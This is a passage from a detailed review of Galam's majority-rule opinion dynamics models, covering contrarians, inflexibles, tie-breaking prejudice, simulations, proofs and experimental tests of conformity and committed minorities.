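*Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* leaves out inflexibles and maps every combination of k and c for groups of two, three and four. Galam finds that small numbers of contrarians often reinforce the effect of prejudice, even though prejudice favours one side and contrarians favour whichever side is behind.

Suppose A wins every tie in groups of four. Without contrarians it needs 23.2% support at the start. Now let 10% of the population be contrarians, and let nobody at all hold A. Contrarians leaving the unanimous B groups create a first 10% of A supporters, and more follow in every round, so that enough of them meet in pairs to win ties:

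0 → 0.10 → 0.14 → 0.18 → 0.22 → 0.27 → 0.34 → 0.43 → 0.56

Opinion A has a majority after eight updates and settles near 90%. Contrarians raise its support above the tipping point, and the prejudice that breaks ties in its favour then raises it further. Contrarians also add supporters to the other side, but that side loses the ties.

Groups of four show four regimes as c increases. When c is very small, there is a tipping point, so the outcome depends on the starting level of support. Above a first threshold, the disfavoured side's attractor disappears, and the side favoured in ties wins from any start. When c exceeds one half, support oscillates as it converges to a single level. That level is slightly below one half for the favoured opinion, because most of those who adopt it after a tie then abandon it. With k = 0.8 and c = 0.75, A ends at 47%. Above a second threshold, support keeps oscillating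 without settling.

| Tie-breaking bias k | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarians above which the start no longer matters | 16.7% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Contrarians above which the lead alternates for ever | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 80.2% |

When people discuss in pairs, 1% of contrarians is enough to remove the influence of the starting level of support. This changes little, since even without contrarians, the prejudice that breaks ties decides the winner unless everybody starts out agreeing.

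From this map Galam concludes that the democratic character expected of free debate is "rarely satisfied", because over most of the map the winner is settled before the debate begins. Averaging his thresholds for groups of four gives a region with few contrarians and a tipping point that covers about 9% of all combinations of k and c. But area on the map doesn't show how often an outcome occurs in real debates. It treats every combination as equally likely, including the half in which most people are contrarians, and nobody knows which combinations occur in practice.

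Even when the winner doesn't depend on initial support, the initial majority wins if the prejudice favours its opinion, as it would under simple majority rule. When there is a tipping point, a minority can still win. With k = 0.8 and 5% contrarians, which Galam counts among the cases where initial support matters, A wins even if it starts with as little as 26% support.

The practical advice to the losing side is therefore to change k or c, since winning more supporters before the debate would be wasted effort. Galam doesn't say how to do this, and he warns that a method that worked could be used to manipulate opinion. He had already combined the two effects in *Fake News*, where he argued that small-group discussion will turn most people against a false story that offends their prejudices, even if an overwhelming majority believed it at first.

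Galam and Cheon combine all the effects in an example with groups of four, k = 0.6, 10% inflexibles on each side and A starting at 20%. If 4% of the floaters are contrarians, A stalls at 23%. If 5% are, A keeps rising and eventually settles at 82%, but part of the rise is very slow, and A needs roughly 55 updates to reach 50%. Their other example of a tiny change with a large effect, 17.0% versus 17.2% inflexibles in groups of three, takes about 170 updates.

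### Different populations, same result

Near fifty-fifty, the equation for groups of four reduces to a simple rule. When more than 4/9 of the population is inflexible, there is a single attractor, and A's final distance from one half is approximately

d ≈ [6(k − 1/2)(1 − a − b) + 5(a − b)] / [18(a + b) − 8]

The first term in the numerator is the advantage from ties. It includes the factor 1 − a − b because only floaters give way in a tie. The second term is the advantage from inflexibles. When 60% of the population is inflexible, a one-point lead in inflexibles has the same effect as about two points of k. A gain in either advantage can offset any loss in the other, so we cannot tell from a final result which of them produced it.

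The next table gives the six combinations Galam worked out with 30% or more inflexibles for A, plus a last row with no inflexibles at all. Galam rounds the results to two decimals.

| Inflexibles for A | Inflexibles for B | k | Contrarians | Final support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.51 | 0 | 50.9% |
| 30% | 31% | 0.51 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 36% | 41% | 0.66 | 0 | 49.5% |
| 36% | 35% | 0.46 | 0 | 49.6% |
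| 40% | 46% | 0.91 | 0 | 50.6% |
| 40% | 48% | 0.90 | 0 | 48.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.504 | 20% | 50.9% |

In the third row, B has a five-point lead in inflexibles but loses most ties, and in the fourth it trails by a point but wins most ties. Galam gives 0.50 for both. With a third decimal, both are narrow defeats for A, so the rounding hides the winner.

The societies in the first and last rows end with the same result, even though three people in five never change their minds in the first, while everyone in the last is open to persuasion and one in five is a contrarian. A series of polls would hardly distinguish them either. The remaining gap to that result shrinks by about 17% per update in the first society and 10% in the last, but if people in the last society talk 1.8 times as often, the two sets of polls look alike.

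Galam and Cheon argue that forecasters don't need exact parameter values, only to know which attractor a population is heading for. That holds when prejudice and inflexibles both clearly favour the same side. It fails, as they acknowledge, near the dividing line, where close elections lie. They also concede that nobody yet has the tools to measure the parameters, and call for work with social scientists to build them.

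The required precision would be hard to achieve. With 30% inflexibles on each side, a survey would need about 23,000 respondents to estimate one side's lead in inflexibles to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, even if its questions identified inflexibles without error. An ordinary poll of 1,000 has a margin of error of nearly five points. Separate estimates of k and c would have errors too.

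Surveying the same people repeatedly would do more than surveying a larger sample to distinguish a society with 60% inflexibles from one with 20% contrarians. The totals are the same in both, but at fifty-fifty, 12.5% of the population changes sides per update in the society with inflexibles, compared with 39% in the one with contrarians.

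## Simulations and theorems: what happens without perfect mixing

The equations so far follow the share p. A computer simulation follows individual agents instead, so it can show what chance does in a population of limited size, and what happens when people keep meeting the same neighbours. For groups of three, the recipe is short:

1. Make a list of N agents. Give opinion A to pN of them and B to the rest. Mark aN holders of A and bN holders of B as inflexible.
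2. Shuffle the list.
3. Cut it into consecutive groups of three. If one or two agents remain, they skip the round.
4. Find each group's majority. Give every floater in the group the majority opinion or, with probability c, the opposite one.
5. Count the holders of A and divide by N. This is the new p.
6. Return to step 2.

For groups of four, step 4 also needs a rule for ties, such as A with probability k.

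### Chance in a finite population

With 1,000 evenly split floaters, the equation leaves support at 50%, but the shuffle gives some groups more As than others, so A wins slightly more or fewer than half of the 333 groups of three. If an independent coin toss filled each seat, the number of groups A wins would typically differ from half by √333/2, or about 9. That is 27 agents, or 2.7 points of support.

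A real shuffle produces errors half as large. There are exactly 500 As to hand out, so a group that gets three of them leaves fewer for the others. Each group's result has a variance of 1/4, of which 3/16 rises and falls with the number of As in the group. That part cancels across the population because the total is fixed. The remaining 1/16 gives a typical random error in one update of

0.43/√N

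or 1.4 points for 1,000 agents and 0.14 points for 100,000.

Far from a tipping point, such errors hardly matter. At one half, however, the slope of 1.5 enlarges every error in each later round. An error in the first round has the longest time to grow, and each later one counts for less by a factor of 1.5. Added together, they are equivalent to an uncertainty of 0.39/√N in the starting position, which gives these chances of an upset:

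| Agents | Random error in one update | Chance that A wins from 49% | Chance that A wins from 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 21% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | practically 0 | 21% |

When 50% support is an attractor, the errors no longer grow, but they persist. With 20% contrarians, support keeps fluctuating around 50%, typically by 3.5 points in a population of 1,000 and by 0.35 points in one of 100,000.

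*Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited* (Lanchier and Taylor, 2013) gives an exact formula for a slightly different simulation, in which only one random group of three meets at a time. If x of N agents start with A, the chance that everyone ends up supporting A equals the chance of getting at most x − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses of a fair coin. With five agents, two of them for A, this is the chance of no heads in two tosses, which is 1/4. With 490 supporters among 1,000 agents the chance is 26%, and with 450 it is 0.08%. Lanchier and Taylor write that they do not know why the formula is so simple.

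For groups of four in which every tie goes against A, A provably needs 76.8% support to win, as in Galam's equation. If A starts a fixed distance above or below that level, the chance of an upset falls exponentially as the population grows.

They also recalculated Galam's hierarchy of elections for a fixed number of supporters. Suppose four of nine voters support A. The nine voters, in groups of three, elect three representatives, who elect a president. A wins in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements, or 21%. If each voter independently supported A with probability 4/9, as Galam assumes, A would win 38% of the time, because there would sometimes be more than four supporters. The difference disappears in large populations.

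Tessone, Toral and colleagues, in *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading*, simulated populations of 1,000 to 1,000,000 with ties that always favour one side. With equal numbers of groups of each size from 1 to 4, the favoured side's tipping point was 21.3%. According to their fitted curve, a favoured minority that starts 2.6 points below the tipping point still wins about one run in six with 1,000 agents. With 100,000 agents, it has the same chance when it starts only 0.26 points below. Part of this variation in outcomes arises because they also assigned the initial opinions at random, so the starting share differed between runs.

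### Is the equation a mean-field approximation?

A mean-field approximation replaces each agent's actual surroundings with the average of the whole population. Tessone and colleagues call Galam's equation a mean-field equation that "neglects possible fluctuations". Galam rejects the label in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*. He says a mean-field treatment lets a single group of three stand for the whole population and updates it once, so A would have a 42.5% chance of winning everybody over from 45% support. His own model repeats the update with new groups each time, and B wins with probability 1. He concludes that the equation is exact and the outcome certain, since reshuffling keeps opinions independent.

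Both conclusions require an infinite population. If 450 of 1,000 agents hold A, each of them has 449 fellow supporters among the other 999, so the opinions in a group are not quite independent. This hardly affects the average result, which is 0.42518 after a true shuffle and 0.42525 in the equation. But a finite population makes the winner uncertain. With 1,000 agents, a side that starts with 49% wins about one debate in five.

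Much of the dispute is about what "mean field" means. The term can refer to ignoring the ties between particular people, or to ignoring chance variation. Reshuffling removes the ties, so Galam is right that his equation loses nothing by ignoring them. Chance variation remains, and it is negligible only in a large population. For a country of millions, the equation is almost exact if people really mix at random.

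*Reshuffling spins with short range interactions* (2005), by Sousa, Malarz and Galam, used a simulated magnet to test Galam's claim that reshuffling differs from averaging over everyone. They placed up to 250,000 atoms on a square grid, where each tended to point the same way as its four neighbours, and measured the temperature at which the magnetism disappeared. In the usual units, this temperature was 2.27 when the atoms stayed in place and 3.03 when the computer rearranged them all at random before every round. Mean-field theory, which averages over all the atoms, gives 4. The difference between 3.03 and 4 supports the claim, since reshuffled atoms still respond to only four others at a time.

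Their other argument is weaker. Near the critical temperature, magnetism grows as a power of the distance from it. They measured a power of 0.31 with reshuffling, whereas mean-field theory gives 1/2. But Galam's equation for contrarians contains a square root, so the winning side's lead also grows with the power 1/2 near the threshold of one sixth. Galam's method for turning the magnet into an equation for groups of five also had problems. It predicted a critical temperature of 3.09 with one standard rule for flipping atoms and 1.59 with another, although the simulations gave the same temperature for both.

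In the magnet, reshuffling in only one round out of five still produced more than half of the full rise in temperature. In a related model, each atom had two real neighbours and two permanent partners assigned by a single shuffle at the start. This model behaved like the magnet with constant reshuffling, so a few fixed but random contacts can replace perfect mixing, at least for atoms.

### What mathematicians have proved

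Gärtner and Zehmakan's *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics* distinguishes two processes that Galam treats as one. In the first, people take seats at random in rooms of various sizes. In the second, which they call the Galam model, each seat independently receives opinion A with probability p. They prove their theorems for independent seats and leave open how well this approximates real people changing rooms. By the calculation above, the averages of the two processes agree almost perfectly, but independent seats double the random error near an even split. The distinction should therefore matter only close to a tipping point.

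In their version, all ties go to B. If all rooms have the same size, at least three, there is exactly one tipping point. From a start at any fixed distance from it, the probability of unanimity for the expected side approaches 1 as the population grows. They prove the same for mixtures of sizes from 3 to 16. The upper limit comes from their method of proof, and they expect the result to hold for larger rooms. The lower limit excludes Galam's standard example, in which people also meet in pairs or stay alone.

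They also prove that the time to unanimity grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the population. With groups of three, a small share p of dissenters becomes about 3p² after one update, so it shrinks faster and faster. If A starts with 45% support, the equation predicts less than one remaining holder of A after eight updates among a thousand agents, and after ten among either a million or a billion. If everyone meets in pairs, the time grows as the logarithm of the population, because a rare opinion that wins all ties can at most double in each round. An opinion held by one agent in a million needs about twenty doublings to reach everyone.

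Tessone and colleagues also found logarithmic growth, but in populations where some people are on their own. In their mixture of group sizes 1 to 4, a tenth of the population is alone in each round. When the favoured side has almost won, almost the only opponents who keep their opinion are those who are alone, so the opposition's share of the population falls by a factor of ten per update instead of being squared.

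There are still no theorems for stubborn or contrarian agents. Gärtner and Zehmakan suggest proving that, with inflexibles, there is a single fixed point between a and 1 − b, but this is not true in general. For groups of three with 10% inflexibles on each side, there are three such points, at 11.3%, 50% and 88.7%, so a proof would have to cover the two attractors as well as the tipping point.

### Neighbours instead of strangers

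Agents in the reshuffled model meet strangers in every round. Tessone and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, giving each agent a fixed place in a row or on a square grid. In each round, the computer divided the row into new segments, or the grid into new rectangles, with sides up to five agents long in the main runs. Each neighbourhood then adopted its majority opinion, and ties went to the favoured side.

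The tipping point now falls towards zero as the population grows. On the grid, a population a hundred times larger has a tipping point about one third as high. This happens because a patch of like-minded neighbours above a certain size tends to expand, since its members outvote intruders and win the ties along its edge. Smaller patches usually disappear. One big enough patch is sufficient, and a larger population is more likely to contain one by chance.

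The favoured opinion takes much longer to win, however. When agents are arranged in a row, a patch grows by only 0.4 agents per update on average. On a grid of 160,000 agents with 20% initial support, patches of the favoured opinion formed early and then spread over several hundred updates. With full reshuffling and the same mix of group sizes, up to five, the tipping point is 34.7%, so an opinion with 20% support would have vanished quickly. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* describes these effects of geography as more dramatic than the effects of chance in a well-mixed population.

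Lanchier and Taylor proved how geography affects a different rule, in which a group adopts A with a probability equal to A's share of the group. In a well-mixed population, this rule has no tipping point, and a side that starts with 45% wins 45% of the time, however many people there are. On an infinite line or flat grid, like-minded regions grow without limit, so any two given people are almost certain to agree eventually. In three or more dimensions, both opinions survive for ever. The theorem doesn't carry over to majority rule, but it shows that geography alone can determine whether disagreement lasts.

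In *Inflexibility and independence*, Crokidakis and de Oliveira (2015) simulated majority rule with and without geography. In a mixed population of 10,000 with equal numbers of inflexibles on both sides, the winner's lead vanished once half of the population was inflexible. This matches the equation's threshold of 25% on each side.

Groups can also ignore their discussion with some probability. If each member's opinion then flips with probability 1/2, the members in effect choose at random. In a mixed population, the majority disappears when this happens in one third of discussions. This matches the threshold of one contrarian in six, because one contrarian has the same effect as two people choosing at random. Making 20% of the population inflexible lowers the threshold to 23% of discussions, again in agreement with the combined equation.

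The threshold was much lower on grids than with full mixing. The first column of numbers comes from the curves that Crokidakis and de Oliveira fitted to their simulations, and the second gives the threshold for the same group size with full mixing.

| Arrangement | Group size | Random decisions that destroy the majority | With full mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat triangular grid | 3 | 6% | 33% |
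| Three-dimensional grid | 5 | 24% | 47% |

No threshold appeared on a ring, and the results suggest that random decisions prevent a lasting majority there. A few neighbours who switch sides by chance can form a patch and then reinforce one another's opinion in later discussions. Reshuffling breaks up such patches. If contrarians on a flat grid have the same effect as groups of coin-tossers, a population with about 3% contrarians would be enough for a hung election, instead of the 17% needed with perfect mixing.

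On flat grids, the winner's lead shrank gradually as the number of inflexibles increased, with no sharp threshold. This happened both for triangles of neighbours and for groups made up of an agent and its four neighbours. Crokidakis and de Oliveira attribute this to the inflexibles' fixed positions, because each one always influences the same few people, whereas reshuffling spreads that influence evenly. These runs gave both sides equal numbers of inflexibles, so they do not test the 17% threshold for a one-sided minority.

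### Why another model gives 10%

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated a threshold of 9.8% of the population, lower than the 17% figure, above which committed agents quickly win over everyone else. As in the one-sided case of Galam and Jacobs, everyone else starts with B and anyone can meet anyone.

In their model, an agent can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. A random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener, choosing one at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener does not hold that opinion, the listener adds it. Otherwise, both drop the other opinion. Committed agents always voice A and never change. Just below the threshold share of committed agents, 65% of the population still hold only B, and just above it B disappears.

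Both thresholds exist because meeting one holder of A is not enough to convert a holder of B. With majority rule, the holder of B must meet two holders of A in the same group. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the two encounters can happen at different times, as long as the listener does not hear B in between. Meeting in pairs does not explain the gap. If listeners adopted whatever they heard, there would be no threshold, and a committed minority of any size would eventually win, as in Galam's version with pairs, where only the ratio of inflexibles matters.

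Holding both opinions is thus a kind of memory, and it has a large effect. With majority rule in groups of three, inflexibles who make up 5% of the population keep only another 0.3% on their side. For the same 5%, the equations of Xie and colleagues give 0.9% who hold only A and 5.5% who hold both opinions. People who hold both voice A half of the time, so they also recruit for A.

In a finite population, the committed side eventually wins even below 9.8%, because unanimity for A is the only state the population can never leave. But the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents, whereas above the threshold it grows only logarithmically. Similarly, if only one side in Galam's model has inflexibles and they make up less than 17% of the population, a long enough run of chance results in their favor would carry that side past the tipping point. In a large population, though,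 this would take longer than any campaign lasts.

Xie and colleagues also simulated networks in which each agent had about ten random contacts. The threshold was slightly lower than with full mixing, but unanimity took longer once the share of committed agents exceeded it. Networks with a few highly connected members gave similar results. The threshold therefore stays close to 10% without perfect mixing when contacts are random, but Xie and colleagues did not test it on grids, where the majority-rule results changed most. *Network resilience* (2020) repeats the 10% figure for fully connected networks.

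Xie and colleagues mention, as a historical parallel, that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the US population. But that 10% includes the whole group, not just committed activists, so it is not evidence for the threshold.

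## Experiments and polls: do people behave as the model assumes?

All the thresholds so far assume that a floater who is outnumbered in a discussion changes sides. Psychologists have tested something close to this since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch seated one participant among six to eight actors posing as participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When the actors agreed on a wrong answer, the 123 participants repeated it 37% of the time.

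### Giving way to a majority

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with students in Bern, with five actors for each participant. Among the 202 participants they analysed, the error rate was 33% without payment and 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. They also asked five yes-or-no political questions. For each question, all the actors said yes in front of some participants and no in front of the others.

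| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Participants saying yes after the actors said yes | Participants saying yes after the actors said no | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% | 23 |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% | 43 |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% | 48 |
| Companies | 46% | 8% | 38 |

If everyone were a floater, participants would always agree with the actors and the difference would be 100 points. The average difference was 38 points, so roughly speaking, 38% of participants adopted the group's answer and 62% answered as they would have anyway.

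What this means for Galam's equation depends on who the 62% are. Suppose first that everyone is a floater who gives way only some of the time, with probability q. For groups of three, the change in one update is then

p' − p = q p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The tipping point stays at one half and only the speed changes. With q = 0.38, A falls from 45% to 38% after five updates, rather than to 17%. But if the same 62% of people never give way, and these inflexibles are divided equally between the two sides, every debate ends in a tie.

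The data suggest something in between. The share of participants who repeated the actors' wrong answer ranged from 10% to 47% across the line tasks, and it varied across the political questions too, so how firmly people hold to their answers depends on the subject. Of the personality traits that Franzen and Mader measured, only openness had a clear effect. They point out that their participants were students among strangers, answering mild questions that few had probably thought about. On a question that divides parties, more people would presumably stand firm.

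People who repeat an answer in public may not believe it, whereas Galam's agents keep their new opinion when they join the next group and when they finally vote in a secret ballot. An experiment by Daniel Mallinson and Peter Hatemi, summarised by Franzen and Mader, comes closer to Galam's setting, though it had only 58 participants. After discussing a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted it.

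In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, Chacoma and Zanette (2015) asked 85 Argentine students 20 questions with numerical answers that could be guessed from general knowledge, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. The students then saw a reference answer and could revise their own. They believed the reference came from an earlier participant or was the average of a group, but a computer had made it up, always within 20% of the truth.

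| Reaction | Reference from one person | Reference from a group |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer | 61% | 53% |
| Moved part of the way | 25% | 38% |
| Adopted the reference | 14% | 9% |

Most answers did not change, and full adoption, the only reaction available to a floater, was the rarest. The distance between the student's answer and the reference made almost no difference, but confidence mattered a lot. According to the curves that Chacoma and Zanette fitted, a student as confident as the other person kept the answer 68% of the time and adopted the reference 8% of the time. A student with no confidence, facing someone with full confidence, kept the answer 10% of the time and adopted the reference 62% of the time. So the floater rule roughly describes people who are unsure of themselves and meet someone who is sure. Confidence rose in 26% of cases and seldom fell, which fits Martins and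 Galam's picture of agents who become more fixed in their opinions as they talk.

Other experiments with numerical estimates gave similar results. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment on which Chacoma and Zanette based theirs. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2016) had 861 participants estimate colour proportions and count objects in pictures, then revise their estimates twice after seeing those of others. They found a similar mixture of reactions, according to *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022). But unlike a vote between two candidates, these estimates have a right answer and allow a compromise.

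*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (2021) reports an experiment in which 148 people in small groups repeatedly chose between two options after seeing what share of their group had picked each one. Models in which people neither stick to their last choice nor follow a rising trend gave unrealistic individual behaviour. Galam's floaters do neither, since they respond only to the current vote in their group.

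### Why the size of the majority matters

In groups of three, a holder of B switches only if both companions hold A, which has chance p². Suppose instead that the chance is p to some power α, and that holders of A switch to B in the same way. The change in one update is then

p' − p = p(1 − p)[p^(α−1) − (1 − p)^(α−1)]

With α = 2 this is Galam's equation. With α = 1 people in effect copy one person at random, and the bracket is zero, so any level of support can persist. With α below 1, leads shrink and support moves toward one half. The tipping point therefore exists only if two people who agree are more than twice as persuasive as one.

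Experiments have not settled whether people behave as the model assumes. Starnini and colleagues describe a debate between psychologists who find α below 1 and others who find it above 1. Values below 1 come mostly from people without strong prior opinions, and values above 1 from people who already have an opinion and hear others contradict it. The second situation is closer to an election, but in one analysis that found α above 1, the estimate was barely distinguishable from 1.

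Starnini and colleagues also mention Asch's finding that a single ally greatly weakens a majority's influence. In Galam's groups of five, two dissenters facing three opponents give way just as surely as one facing four. This conflict with Asch's finding doesn't arise in his groups of three, because a dissenter there never has an ally.

### Looking for contrarians

A person who rejects the majority's view may be a contrarian or may just have a different opinion. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the person would have chosen alone. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, predicted this choice instead of asking the same question twice, because people might repeat their first answer to be consistent. Participants first compared each of two paintings with a third. From these choices the researchers predicted which of the two a participant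 preferred. They then showed the participant what two other group members had chosen and asked the participant to choose between the two paintings. They used the same method with difficult knowledge questions.

The 270 students in this experiment worked in groups of three, the group size in Galam's basic equation. In some sessions, another participant looked at each group's choices and picked one member to receive 10 euros. In others, the person picked lost 10 euros, and in a control condition nobody judged the choices. In a second experiment, groups of four designed colours, and a participant gained or lost 2 euros each time the person judging the group picked that participant's colour.

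In the control condition, Dvorak and colleagues found a single type of participant, who tended to conform. The threat of punishment made people conform more, and the chance of a reward made them conform less. A type who moved away from the others' choices appeared only when there was a reward, and made up 13% to 35% of participants depending on the task.

If contrariness depends on what people gain by standing out, a fixed c is hard to justify. Contrariness should then differ between a dinner with friends and a television studio, and there is no reason to expect one sixth of the population to be contrarian in ordinary conversation. The laboratory figures can't be used as values of c either, because they count people who oppose the others more often than they follow them. The share of such people would equal c only if they opposed the others every time.

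Contrariness also seems to be partly a lasting trait. In the sessions with paintings and rewards, participants who scored one standard deviation above average on a conformity questionnaire had an 85% chance of belonging to the conformist type, compared with 49% for those one standard deviation below. The more contrariness is a lasting trait, the further the threshold for a tied election rises from 16.7% towards 37.5%, the value for permanent contrarians.

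In other experiments, people rarely moved away from others' answers or opinions. In Chacoma and Zanette's data, at most 3.9% of answers moved away from the reference, and this figure includes answers that overshot it. Starnini and colleagues report experiments in which people mostly moved towards the opinions they saw, whether or not they liked the source. A follow-up found weak evidence of movement away, and only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. The people who moved away seem more like opponents of a rival camp than like Galam's contrarians, who oppose whoever has just won.

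### A planted minority

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested directly whether a committed minority can convert a group. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only the name their partner had typed.

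Each group soon settled on one name. Planted participants then began typing a different name and kept typing it whatever their partners typed. They acted as inflexibles on one side only, and nobody could identify them.

| Planted minority | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% of the group | 5 | On average, 6% of the others used the new name at the end |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | Between 72% and 100% of the others used it |

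The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, one more planted person made the difference between failure and success. The experiment had only ten groups, but the result supports the general idea that a small change in the number of committed people can have a large effect.

The experiment by Centola and colleagues does not support Galam's threshold. In his model, if people meet in groups of three, 21% inflexibles on one side would win a majority after about twelve updates. If people meet only in pairs and ties are fair, as in his 2010 paper, the same 21% would win over almost everyone within 45 updates. The trials lasted about 45 rounds on average, yet the 21% minority failed. The threshold of Xie and colleagues is even lower, at 9.8%, and Centola and colleagues state that their results disagree with it.

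The reason seems to be memory. Centola and colleagues' own model assumes that people type the name they have met most often in their last twelve or so encounters, and it predicted about 80% of participants' choices. A planted minority must therefore outweigh a series of remembered encounters instead of winning one discussion. In their simulations of large populations, the threshold was 24.2%, rising to 40% if people remembered their last 100 encounters. They do not regard 25% as a universal value.

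A vote differs from this game in ways that could move the threshold in either direction. People in the game earned money only by matching their partner, so those who changed too early earned less, whereas a voter can disagree with every friend in a secret ballot without penalty. Players also didn't care which name won. In simulations where people benefited twice as much from the new name, fewer than 10% committed agents were enough, and a similar preference for the old name raised the threshold only slightly. Finally, no planted participants defended the old name, whereas both sides in an election have people who never change their minds. In Galam's equation, the outcome then depends mainly on the difference between the sizes of these two groups.

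### Opinions outside the laboratory

The physicist Daniel Stein and the psychologist Mirta Galesic tested models of this general kind, as the science writer Rachel Brazil (2020) reports in *The physics of public opinion*. They used several surveys from 2008 and 2009 that followed the opinions of 80 students in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No single rule worked for every topic. For habits such as exercise and diet, the best rule was that students adopt the majority view among their contacts, but on scientific questions they were more likely to follow someone they considered an expert.

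Bluetooth signals that recorded which students were physically near one another gave the most accurate map of who influenced whom, even where they contradicted the students' own lists of contacts. This supports Galam's emphasis on casual meetings. It also suggests that people keep meeting the same neighbours, whereas in his equation everyone is reshuffled after each discussion.

Galesic's model reproduced the changes of belief among 94 Americans whom she surveyed four times in 2016 about guns, terrorism and vaccination. It used information about each person's contacts and initial values, which Galam's equation does not include. Two surveys, of 973 and 669 people, supported a later model in the same tradition, presented in *Networks of Beliefs* by Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2025). These results show that statistical physics can help describe changes of belief, but neither study tested majority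 rule in small random groups.

Rachel Brazil also describes a study by Hernan Makse and colleagues that looked for tipping points in polls. They compared the share of people who called their country's economy "bad" or "very bad" with the share who said "very bad", in 260 polls from 59 countries. The relationship was roughly linear until the European debt crisis of 2009, when several countries departed from it. In some cases, 20% with extreme views was enough to reach a tipping point, and the researchers could reproduce this only by including stubborn people in their model. This is close to Galam and Jacobs's 17%, but holding an extreme view is different from refusing to change it. The crisis also affected everyone at once, so views could have worsened without people influencing each other.

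Election results are a weaker test of Galam's model than they seem. According to a literature survey by Starnini and colleagues, Fernández-Gracia and others showed in 2014 that the voter model reproduces how vote shares varied among US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. In the voter model, people copy one contact at random, which is the case α = 1 and has no tipping point. If a model without majority rule reproduces the pattern, the pattern cannot be evidence for majority rule. Another study explained similar data by combining peer influence with outside influence, such as the media, whereas Galam's model excludes outside influence once the debate begins. Starnini and colleagues present Galam's model as a forecast of the 2020 US election, not as a fit to past votes or polls.

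In the European Social Survey, the distribution of answers varies less from year to year than between countries or topics, yet surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their minds. This pattern fits a population with many contrarians better than one made up only of floaters, whose opinions would move towards unanimity.

### How one could measure the parameters

The shares of inflexibles, a and b, are the easiest to estimate because pollsters often ask voters whether their choice is final. Suppose that 45% of voters support A and 70% of them call their choice final, while 55% support B and 60% of them do. Taking the answers literally gives a = 31.5% and b = 33%.

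However, people may overestimate how firm their choice is, and the equation for groups of three is sensitive to this. The next table assumes that, on both sides, the same proportion of those who call their choice final would change it.

| Share of "final" choices that are not final | a | b | Support for A in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 46.0% |
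| 25% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 36.2% |

In the last row, a narrow defeat becomes a heavy one because fewer than half of the population are inflexible, so majorities amplify B's advantage again. Asking the same voters repeatedly would give better estimates than asking them once about the future. When support is evenly split, a floater in a group of three has a one in four chance of switching at each update. After ten updates, only about 6% of floaters would never have switched, so nearly everyone who hadn't switched would be an inflexible. But the researcher would need to know how long ten updates take.

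Contrarians are harder to measure, because one has to know a person's opinion before a conversation, the majority opinion in it, and the person's opinion afterwards. Dvorak and colleagues' method supplies all three, but in a laboratory with artificial stakes. Polls that ask respondents about the people around them could supply some of this information. Galesic asked voters how their friends and acquaintances intended to vote in the 2018 US midterm elections. The answers gave a Democratic lead of 9 points, against an actual lead of 8.6, while asking people only about themselves gave 12. The same question could test the reshuffling assumption. If people mixed at random, supporters of A and B would report the same mixture of opinions among those they talk to.

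To measure the tie-breaking bias k, researchers would have to find evenly divided groups and record which opinion they ended up with. Married couples, whom Kułakowski and Nawojczyk used for their test, are the obvious candidates if both partners state their views before they discuss the issue. Because Galam allows this bias to differ from one issue to another, researchers would have to repeat the measurement for every debate, before its outcome was known.

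The length of an update is also uncertain. Galam told Rachel Brazil that one could last from a few days to two weeks, and that updates speed up as an election approaches. An eight-week campaign would then contain between 4 and about 19 updates. In a population of floaters, a party that starts at 49% would suffer an ordinary defeat after 4 updates but be wiped out after about 19.

It is also hard to tell from polls how long one update takes. If a small lead grows by half in a week, that could be one update in a population of floaters, where the slope at one half is 1.5, or 2.2 updates in a population with 10% contrarians, where the slope is 1.2. Poll totals show only the combined effect of the slope and the number of updates.

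### A test that needs only polls

The model makes one prediction that does not depend on how long an update takes. As long as the initial majority wins, a small lead should grow faster as it gets larger, then slow down as it approaches its final size. For groups of three with equal numbers of inflexibles or contrarians on both sides, growth is fastest when the lead is 1/√3, or about 58%, of its final size. The next table shows how many points a lead gains in one update.

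| Current lead | Floaters only | 20% inflexibles on each side | 20% contrarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 points | +5.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
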